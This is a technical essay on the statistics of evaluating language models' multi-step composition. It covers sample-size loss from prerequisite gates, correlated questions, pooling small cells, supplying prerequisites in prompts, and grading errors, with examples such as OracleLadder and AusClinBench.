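An evaluator decides how many questions to write but not how many will pass the gate. With 267 eight-fact questions and a pass rate of 36%, 96 pass on average, so about half the time fewer than 96 will pass. To be 95% sure of getting at least 96, the evaluator would need about 305 questions.

If the questions are independent, having few left after the gate is mainly a planning problem. The standard error of the conditional failure rate R is then about √(R(1 − R)/(nP)), where n is the number of questions written and P is the gate pass rate. This is the usual formula, with the expected number of passing questions, nP, as the sample size.

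However, questions that share facts are not independent. The 390 questions in *Composition Collapse* use only 79 facts, and the average fact appears in about 32 questions. If the facts were drawn at random, two eight-fact questions would share at least one fact 59% of the time, compared with 5% for two-fact questions.

A small change in what a model knows can therefore change the denominator a lot. If the model passes 60 of the 79 facts, it passes the gate on about 10% of the eight-fact questions. If it passes three more facts, that rises to about 15%, so the sample grows by half.

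The number of passing questions changes between tables. One table has 53 in the four-fact group and another has 66, for what appears to be the same untrained Qwen2.5 on the same questions. The failure rates are close, at 69.8% and 66.7%. For a copy trained on questions of two, four and six facts, the two reported rates for the four-fact group are 24.1% and 30.8%. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

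Questions that share facts can also fail together. If a model tends to put one event in the wrong place in a sequence, it may fail many of the questions that include that event. Ten such failures are then weaker evidence than ten failures on unrelated questions, and the exact intervals above are too narrow. This matters most for the long questions, since the 30 two-fact questions contain only 60 facts in total, counting repeats, and most of them may not overlap.

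Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, such as several about the same passage. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats each math problem in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. If shared facts had the same effect as MGSM's translations, 96 passing questions would give about as much precision as 27 independent ones.

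Miller's formula assigns each question to one cluster, but a question that uses eight facts belongs to eight clusters. Putting all questions that share a fact in the same cluster would leave almost every question in one cluster. An evaluator could instead recalculate the failure rate 79 times, each time leaving out every question that uses one of the facts. Large changes in the rate would show that the result depends on a few facts. The evaluator could also fit a statistical model with a separate effect for each fact.

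Paraphrases of a single fact also form a cluster, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. The 316 single-fact probes in *Composition Collapse* should likewise count as 79 facts in any estimate of how precise the stability scores are.

### Where failure passes 50%

Yu and colleagues estimate the number of facts at which each model's failure rate passes 50% by interpolating linearly between the results for neighboring question lengths. For Qwen3 on interval questions, they place this point between four and six facts.

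| Facts per interval question | Qwen3's failures | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 of 17 | 41% | 18 to 67% |
| 6 | 4 of 7 | 57% | 18 to 90% |
| 8 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28 to 99% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the failure rate could already be above 50% at four facts or still be below it at eight. These 29 questions therefore give little information about where the rate crosses 50%. Yu and colleagues say they based their ranges on exact intervals, but a range of four to six facts is much too narrow to have come from them.

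Combining the three types of longer question gives a better estimate. Qwen3 failed 25 of 44 questions in the four-fact group (interval 41% to 72%) and 17 of 22 in the six-fact group (55% to 92%). Its failure rate therefore probably passes 50% before six facts, but it is unclear whether this happens before or after four. Qwen2.5 failed 37 of 53 questions in the four-fact group, and the interval starts at about 56%, so its failure rate probably passes 50% before four facts.

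The straight line is also hard to interpret. The two-fact questions involve a simpler task than the longer ones, so a rise in failure between two and four facts reflects both the added facts and the change in task. The four-fact group also includes 30 questions with seven facts. Reporting the failure rate for each length and type, with counts, would be more informative than reporting a single crossing point.

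### Getting enough passing questions

The most direct remedy is to write more long questions. Most benchmarks have about the same number of questions at each length, so after gating, the smallest samples are for the longest questions, where failure is expected to be most common.

A more efficient method is to test the single facts first and build questions only from those the models know. Yu and colleagues did this in one side test, using 113 facts that three models had answered reliably. All four models tested passed the gate on all 360 questions. Qwen3 failed none of them, which gives an exact interval of 0% to 1%, compared with 0% to 20% in the main benchmark. DeepHermes failed 59, or 16% (13% to 21%).

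This is much stronger evidence that Qwen3 is better at short questions, though the gap is 16 points instead of 47. The 360 questions still share facts, and several models know those facts well, so the rates may not apply to more obscure facts.

An evaluator can also ask each question that remains after the gate several times. In an example where difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that a second answer cuts the variance by a third and that many answers cut it by up to two thirds. At that limit, 11 questions would be as informative as 33 answered once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in comparisons of two models, variation in their answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Repetition helps only if the answers can vary, so it would not have helped Yu and colleagues, who always took the model's most likely output.

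#### Pooling small cells

A hierarchical model estimates all the cells together and moves the noisiest ones toward the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives a standard formula:

estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (Z − μ).

Here Z is the cell's observed rate, σ is its standard error, μ is the average rate across cells, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between cells. Qwen3 failed 4 of 7 interval questions, a rate of 57% with a standard error of 19 points. If similar cells averaged 80% and τ were 10 points, the estimate would be 75%. With 40 failures on 70 questions, it would be 63%, because the cell's own data would count for more.

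If the evaluator calculates σ from the observed rate, this formula doesn't work for 11 failures out of 11, because the standard error is zero and the estimate stays at 100%. A beta-binomial model avoids this problem by, in effect, adding imaginary earlier results to each cell. If these were 8 failures out of 10, the estimate would be 19 out of 21, or 90%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses this kind of model for tasks of different sizes.

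*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) provides a framework for fitting statistical models of this kind to AI evaluations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a version for comparing several language models that also works when some results are missing. The US standards agency NIST found that these statistical models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but require more assumptions. After a gate, the most doubtful assumption is that the questions it removed resemble the ones that passed.

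Adding the cells together can mislead. In their study of function composition, Khandelwal and Pavlick searched inside the models for traces of the intermediate answer, such as a book's author when the question was the author's birth year. Across all tasks combined, the traces looked clearer when the final answer was right than when it was wrong, but within individual tasks they were often strong for wrong answers too. Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute the overall difference mainly to the unequal numbers of examples from each task.

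#### Minimum cell sizes

Khandelwal and Pavlick also exclude from their main analysis of these traces any task with fewer than ten examples on which the model got every step and the whole composition right. For the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, this excluded 6 of 18 tasks, including two that had started with about 5,000 examples each. They show the results for the excluded tasks separately, which is better than leaving them out entirely.

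Their rule, which drops tasks with too few successes, makes sense for studying how a model reaches correct answers, but it would be a bad rule for reporting failure rates. If a model passed every step in 100 examples and failed the composition in 95 of them, the task would have only five successes and would be dropped. The remaining tasks would make the model look better than it is. A minimum for failure rates should depend on the number of questions on which the model passed every step, regardless of whether its final answers were correct.

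Cells that meet a minimum size can still be imprecise. With 5 failures out of 10, the exact interval is 19% to 81%. Reporting the counts is more useful than setting a minimum, because readers can then calculate the intervals themselves. Miller recommends printing the number of questions and clusters beside each score. For a gated evaluation, this means the number of questions written, passed and failed, and the number of distinct facts they are based on.

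### A stricter gate or a larger sample

A stricter gate lets through fewer lucky answers but also leaves fewer questions. The table shows the expected results for 120 questions that each require eight facts. As in the earlier example, the model knows 70% of the facts and gets the others right half the time, but here it also answers 5% of the probes about facts it knows incorrectly.

| Rule for each fact | Questions that pass | Passing questions with every fact known |
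|---|---|---|
| One probe, right | 23 | 5 |
| Four probes, at least three right | 17 | 6 |
| Four probes, all right | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The strictest rule gives the cleanest sample but usually leaves only one or two questions. The one-probe rule leaves 23, which seems like a useful number, but most of them pass only because of a lucky answer. Allowing one mistake in four keeps slightly more of the questions whose facts the model knows than the one-probe rule does, and lets through fewer of the others. About two thirds of the questions that pass this way still include an unstable fact, so 120 questions are too few under any rule in the table.

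Some gates are stricter than the task requires. When a task has two possible routes, Khandelwal and Pavlick require the model to pass the steps of both. For example, a model can give the Spanish for the opposite of a word by finding the opposite first or by translating first. Either route is enough, so the second requirement removes questions without testing anything the model needs.

The paraphrase check in *Composition Collapse* removes 15% to 44% of the questions, which makes the intervals about 8% to 34% wider. It also lowers the overall failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Qwen2.5's overall rate comes from 153 questions and has a margin of error of about 8 points before allowing for shared facts, so the correction and the sampling error are similar in size. The sampling error is much larger for a cell with 11 questions, where writing more questions would help more than adding another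 check.

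## Supplying the prerequisites instead of conditioning on them

An evaluator can avoid excluding questions by giving the model the prerequisites. In a *supplied-prerequisite test* of the telephone question, the prompt gives the dates 1876 and 1903 and then asks which invention came first. Every model gets the same facts, whether or not it already knew them, so the failure rate covers the whole benchmark and all models are scored on the same questions. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, this failure rate is the 35% that could not be calculated from the gated results alone.

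The two methods also measure slightly different abilities. A model that passes the gate still has to recall both dates and compare them in a single answer, while a model given the dates in the prompt only has to compare them. A model that can recall each date separately but can't recall both in the same answer would fail after the gate, but might succeed with the dates supplied.

Supplying facts changes the prompt, which causes problems of its own. A list of the relevant facts shows the model which facts matter, which can reveal much of the method. A longer prompt can also distract a model, and the supplied text can contain the final answer. To measure the effect of the supplied content, the evaluator needs control prompts that look similar but contain the wrong content.

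### Three levels of help in OracleLadder

OracleLadder both tests the steps separately and supplies prerequisites. For each of its 354 math problems, GPT-5.4 Thinking used a worked solution to write a list of steps with known answers. Wang and colleagues tested six models on each step alone and then on the whole problem at three levels of help: none, a "roadmap" that lists the steps, and the roadmap plus the answer to every step. Each model had eight tries at the whole problem at each level of help. It passed a step or a whole problem if at least one try was correct.

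Combining the two tests gives five types of failure.

| Name in the paper | Every step solved alone | Least help that solved the problem | Share of problems, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap gap | Yes | Roadmap | 7–12% |
| Milestone-execution gap | Yes | Roadmap and answers | 2–7% |
| Composition gap | Yes | None worked | 33–48% |
| Missing-milestone gap | No | Roadmap, with or without answers | 2–4% |
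| Capability gap | No | None worked | 6–16% |

The models solved the remaining 15% to 45% without help. Some of the labels are stronger than the tests support. For example, a model with a milestone-execution gap solved every step alone, but perhaps only once in eight tries, so the supplied answers may have helped only by replacing a step it solves unreliably.

The composition gap is the largest type for all six models, and it is a stricter category than failure after a gate because it excludes problems the model solves with help. Without help, gpt-oss-20b failed 165 (54%) of the 306 problems whose steps it had all solved. It solved 47 of the 165 when given a roadmap or when given the answers as well, which leaves 118 (39% of the 306). For each of the six models, only 20% to 28% of such failures were solved with help. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of help, because the two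 levels of help gave the model 16 more tries, and the MATH500 retest showed that more tries alone can solve some problems.

The composition gap was largest partly because the earlier screening with Qwen3-8B-Base nearly matches that category's definition. For MATH500 and the AIME competition, Wang and colleagues no longer required the screening model to solve the steps. GPT-5.4 also wrote about five steps per problem instead of two, and the tested model, Qwen3-8B, solved only 29% of the MATH500 steps and 38% of the AIME steps on their own. None of the 35 MATH500 problems and one of the 38 AIME problems then fell into the composition gap, while nearly all the unsolved problems counted as capability gaps. The finding that composition is the main weakness therefore applies only to the 354 selected problems.

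#### What the control prompts show

Wang and colleagues also gave the models a roadmap from a different problem, general advice to break the problem into smaller steps, and the right roadmap with wrong answers. The table shows how many of the 354 problems each model solved at least once in eight tries.

| Model | No help | Another problem's roadmap | General advice | Right roadmap | Right roadmap, wrong answers | Right roadmap and answers |
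|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 56 | 72 | 107 | 103 | 121 |
| OutcomeRL-2K | 106 | 107 | 108 | 135 | 122 | 133 |
| MilestoneRL-2K | 96 | 78 | 96 | 123 | 119 | 140 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 163 | 164 | 183 | 187 | 194 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 48 | 60 | 94 | 73 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 140 | 152 | 169 | 160 | 163 |

(OutcomeRL-2K and MilestoneRL-2K are versions of Qwen3-8B-Base with further reinforcement learning. The first received rewards only for right final answers, and the second also for right steps.)

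The right roadmap helped every model, and neither a longer prompt nor general advice can explain the improvement. MilestoneRL-2K solved 18 fewer problems with an irrelevant roadmap than with no help (p = 0.010). A badly written set of prerequisites could also lower scores, and the evaluator would then see failures that the prompt had caused.

The answers to the steps mattered much less than the list of steps. With the right roadmap, gpt-oss-20b solved 187 problems with wrong step answers and 194 with right ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.32). DeepSeek-V3.1 solved slightly fewer problems with the roadmap and the right answers than with the roadmap alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models can recover from wrong answers if they have enough room to reason. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which steps to take, and a gate on the separate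 steps does not give this planning help.

The roadmap also helped on AIME problems. Qwen3-8B solved 2 of the 38 without help, 5 with an irrelevant roadmap, 5 with general advice, and 17 with the right roadmap. On ten programming problems, where the steps were helper functions, its success rate per try rose from 6% to 41% with a plan and to 89% with working code for every helper. That last increase is hard to attribute to better combining of the steps, since the supplied code is already much of the solution.

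One advantage of supplying the steps is that the result depends less on how finely someone divides the problem. When GPT-5.4 wrote roadmaps with about eight steps instead of two, gpt-oss-20b had the same outcome with the roadmap on 28 of 33 problems. With roadmaps from Inkling, the second model mentioned earlier, the outcome was the same on 44 of 53 (83%), compared with about 52% expected by chance. With gating, finer steps left the gate-passing set almost empty, as an earlier section described.

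### How many of OracleLadder's failures are real

An automatic grader marked all the answers by checking whether each was mathematically equal to the reference answer. To estimate how many failures were grading errors, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the problems in the composition gap. It flagged 22–29% of each model's cases as having a faulty reference answer or a correct answer that the grader could not read. Without these cases, the composition gap falls from 33–48% of problems to 24–37%.

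The corrected range is quite uncertain because the review and the authors' audit often flagged different problems. Both checked the same 74 problems. The audit flagged 20 and the review flagged 15, but only 6 were flagged by both. This agreement is only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If every problem flagged by either were a grading error, the error rate would be 39% (29 of 74), and MilestoneRL-2K's composition gap would fall from 47% to about 29%, rather than to the reported 36%.

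A separate check also suggests that the automatic grader was too strict. GPT-5.5 graded 997 responses and accepted 127 that the automatic grader had rejected. One author judged 34 of these disagreements without seeing either verdict. The automatic grader had missed a correct answer in 18 cases and used a faulty reference answer in 6, while GPT-5.5 had been too lenient in 10.

The most informative check is on the problems that looked most like failures to combine. In the earlier audit of 100 unsolved MilestoneRL-2K problems, 26 had a faulty reference answer, and both raters judged only 18 to be genuine failures to combine. Wang and colleagues reran the same model on those 18 with varying amounts of help, and it solved 11, including 6 with no help.

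They later retested the 18 problems with the roadmap and all the step answers, and graded the results by hand. The company that hosted MilestoneRL-2K had retired its base model, so they used Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same size. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight tries, and 14 at least six times. The reference answer or the required answer format was flawed in 14 of the 18. On one of these, Qwen3-8B gave the right maximum in every try and then listed the points where it occurs, but the automatic grader read only the last part.

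Of the two problems that Qwen3-8B never solved, one had wrong step answers. The other is a convincing failure because the model solved each step on its own in all eight tries but, when given both answers, gave the area as 5 or 65/4 every time instead of 19/4. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight tries.

Qwen3-8B's 16 successes make the original label doubtful for most of the 18 cases, which were supposed to be the clearest ones. They do not prove that MilestoneRL-2K could have combined the steps, because Qwen3-8B is a different model. Failures to combine supplied steps do exist, but the 24–37% figure is poor evidence of how common they are.

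### Supplying the text of a rule

Giving models the prerequisite almost eliminated their failures in a test of Australian health rules. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about matters such as which medicines the government subsidizes and when a vaccine is due. Each model answered each question once without help and once with the text of the rule that settles it. The main analysis excludes 15 questions that do not suit this comparison and cases where a model declined to answer without the rule, leaving 3,398 model-question pairs.

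| | Right with the rule | Wrong with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 2,607 (76.7%) | 26 (0.8%) |
| Wrong without it | 684 (20.1%) | 81 (2.4%) |

Supplying the rule lowered the failure rate from 22.5% to 3.1%. Epstein calls the 684 cases "recall failures" and the 81 cases "reasoning failures". The 3.1% also includes the 26 cases where the model was wrong only when given the rule.

Supplying a rule can come close to supplying the answer. On 37 of the questions, the supplied text contained a number or phrase from the answer key that was not in the question. By Epstein's count, supplying the rule fixed 92% of the failures on those questions and 81% on the others, so copying probably explains only part of the improvement. The supplied text was also always the exact passage the answer key was based on, whereas a product that has to search for the rule could find an old version or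 the wrong passage.

Epstein's most useful lesson for other evaluators is that answer wording can inflate the count of reasoning failures. Many of the 168 apparent reasoning failures in an earlier release were correct answers worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" for "entire_limb". Epstein then gave nine questions with written answers a fixed list of options and reran every model on them, and reasoning failures on those questions fell from 107 to 16. Some of that drop may be because recognizing an answer in a list is easier than producing it. Ignoring differences in capitals, dashes, underscores and articles would have removed only 25 of the 107 failures.

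Grading errors like these matter more here because few real failures remain. Random variation is also a problem at this level, since two identical runs of one model differed on 2.8% of the answers. Epstein therefore does not treat either the 2.4% or the 0.8% as an effect of the model alone.

One question still seems to show a real failure to apply a rule. The text allowed an exception in "exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models chose the option that no exception applied. Random slips would probably have been spread over several questions.

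A supplied prerequisite can also be wrong. Epstein used a 2017 text for a question about rheumatic fever, although the guideline had changed in 2020. As a result, 19 models that gave the current answer were marked wrong under the old key. Epstein corrected the key and discarded the answers models had given with the outdated text.

### Correct, wrong and missing prerequisites

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, applied this method to 12 models that take images and video as well as text. They split ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and specified which depend on which. A model that puts several camera views in the wrong order, for example, may have misjudged where the camera was. For each smaller task with prerequisites, they measured accuracy with no prerequisite answers supplied, with correct ones, and with wrong ones.

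One argument for supplying prerequisites in the prompt, rather than testing them with separate sub-questions, is that a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect what it relies on in the full task. This is a reasonable objection to gates. But a model may use a fact given in the prompt differently from one it has worked out itself, so supplying the fact does not fully solve the problem.

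| Type of task | Accuracy with nothing supplied | With correct prerequisites | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

The models did worst on the cognitive tasks without help, but did better on them than on the spatial and temporal tasks when given correct prerequisites. Over half of the errors on cognitive tasks disappeared with this help, so an evaluator who looked only at the unaided results might mistake reasoning for the main weakness.

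Some of the improvement may have come from the form of the help. When a correct answer concerned a location, Hu and colleagues also marked it on the image, but they gave wrong answers only as text. They drew the wrong answers at random from the possible ones. Wrong answers lowered every model's accuracy on perception and spatial tasks but raised it for 10 of the 12 models on cognitive tasks, by at most 12 points, compared with an average gain of about 32 from correct answers. In one long chain of planning steps, however, a wrong previous answer eventually raised accuracy by about 30 points, as much as a correct one did.

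A wrong answer can help because it comes with its sub-question, which suggests what to work out. OracleLadder separates the effect of knowing the steps from the effect of having the answers by using a roadmap that lists only the steps. All six models did better with the right roadmap and wrong answers than with no help, which is consistent with this explanation.

#### Which prerequisites matter

Hu and colleagues also supplied prerequisites one at a time. If p₀ is the accuracy on the full task with nothing supplied and p₁ the accuracy with one correct prerequisite, their S-score is

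S = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

or zero if this is negative. In one task, a single prerequisite raised accuracy from 27% to 65%, so S = 0.38 / 0.73, or 52%. A companion measure, the N-score, starts with all prerequisites supplied and gives the share of successes lost when one is withdrawn.

The S-score is a lower limit on the share of failures that the prerequisite fixes, because it uses only the net change. AusClinBench shows the difference because it records both answers to each question. The rule fixed 684 of 765 failures (89%), but 26 new failures appeared. The net improvement of 658 gives an S-score of 86%.

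Supplying only the most helpful prerequisite achieved 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. The 84% figure may be somewhat too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often high partly by chance. The most helpful prerequisite was rarely the one the models were worst at. In tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the one the models were worst at achieved 36% of the full gain, compared with 76% for the one with the highest S-score.

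Gates normally treat every prerequisite as equally necessary, so supplying prerequisites one at a time could show which sub-questions belong in the gate.

### Facts in the prompt and a gate as well

Yu and colleagues combined the two methods to test Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 165 questions about invented family relationships, locations and quantities, and put all the necessary facts in the prompt. They counted only the questions for which the model answered every sub-question correctly.

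| Kind of question | Questions | Passed the gate | Whole wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship, mother's line | 33 | 8 | 5 |
| Kinship, father's line | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Locations, eastward | 33 | 12 | 11 |
| Locations, northward | 33 | 6 | 5 |
| Quantities | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 165 | 36 | 28 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages in the paper. The total is 28 out of 36 (78%), but Yu and colleagues report 88.9%, which would be 32 out of 36, and do not explain the difference. The Wilson interval for 28 out of 36 is 62% to 88%, so the failure rate is high in either case.

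Yu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is combining facts rather than retrieving them. The test does show that this model can fail even when the prompt contains every fact it needs. But the model also failed the gate on 129 of the 165 questions. The facts were in the prompt, so it must have had trouble reading them, applying them or giving its answers in the required form. Any of these problems could also have caused some of the 28 failures on whole questions.

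The result provides little evidence about the historical questions in the main benchmark, because following an invented family tree is a different task from sorting dates. A more direct test would put the dates in the prompt for the original 390 questions. The evaluator could then score all of them and compare the failure rate with the gated one.

### Measures that need no gate

Another approach is to calculate how often a model should succeed if combining the parts added no difficulty. In 2024, Arian Hosseini and co-authors chained pairs of grade-school math problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. They compared accuracy on the chained pairs with the product of the accuracies on the first and second problems when posed separately. If a model solves 90% of the first problems and 80% of the second, the baseline is 72%, so a model that solves 60% of the chained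 pairs falls short by 12 percentage points.

This uses every question and changes the prompt only by chaining the problems. But the product equals the share of questions with both parts right only if success on one part is uncorrelated with success on the other. In general, that share is p₁p₂ plus the covariance between the two successes. Suppose a model knows both parts of half the questions and neither part of the rest. Its accuracy on each part is 50%, so the product is 25%. If it gets 25% of the compound questions right, it seems to combine the parts perfectly, even though it failed half of the questions whose parts it knows.

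The difference was modest for the crowdworkers in AgentCoMa. Multiplying their accuracies on the two kinds of step gives 75.5%, while they got both steps right on 78.9% of the items. An evaluator who asks each sub-question several times can reduce the problem by multiplying the success rates within each question and then averaging the products across questions. This accounts for differences in difficulty between questions and needs no rule for when a prerequisite counts as passed.

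The *integration gap* in *Where Does Composition Break?* compares the same parts in two settings. For each part of a caption, a vision-language model has to choose between the right caption and one with that part replaced, such as "chair" for "sofa". It does this once with a short caption about that part and once with the full caption. If Rec is its accuracy with the short captions and Comp its accuracy with the full ones, the gap is

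Δ = 1 − Comp / Rec.

The gap is a loss relative to Rec, not a difference in percentage points. CLIP-B/32, an older model that matches images with text, had a Rec of 69.5% and a gap of 2.28%, so it lost about 1.6 points. CE-CLIP, a version with further training on compositional tasks, recognized more parts (72.6%) but had a larger gap (3.72%). It also improved the most over CLIP-B/32 on an ordinary benchmark, so that benchmark hid its greater loss on full captions. The gap was only 0.18% for Qwen3-VL-8B and negative for two models that did slightly better with the full captions.

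The gaps look smaller than they should because random guessing scores 50% in both settings. CLIP-B/32 loses 1.6 points, about 8% of its 19.5-point margin over chance on the short captions. CE-CLIP loses about 12% of its margin.

A model can also have a small integration gap and still get many whole captions wrong, because the measure averages over the parts. A model that judges each of eight parts correctly 90% of the time in both settings has no gap, but if its mistakes are independent, it would judge all eight correctly for only 43% of captions.
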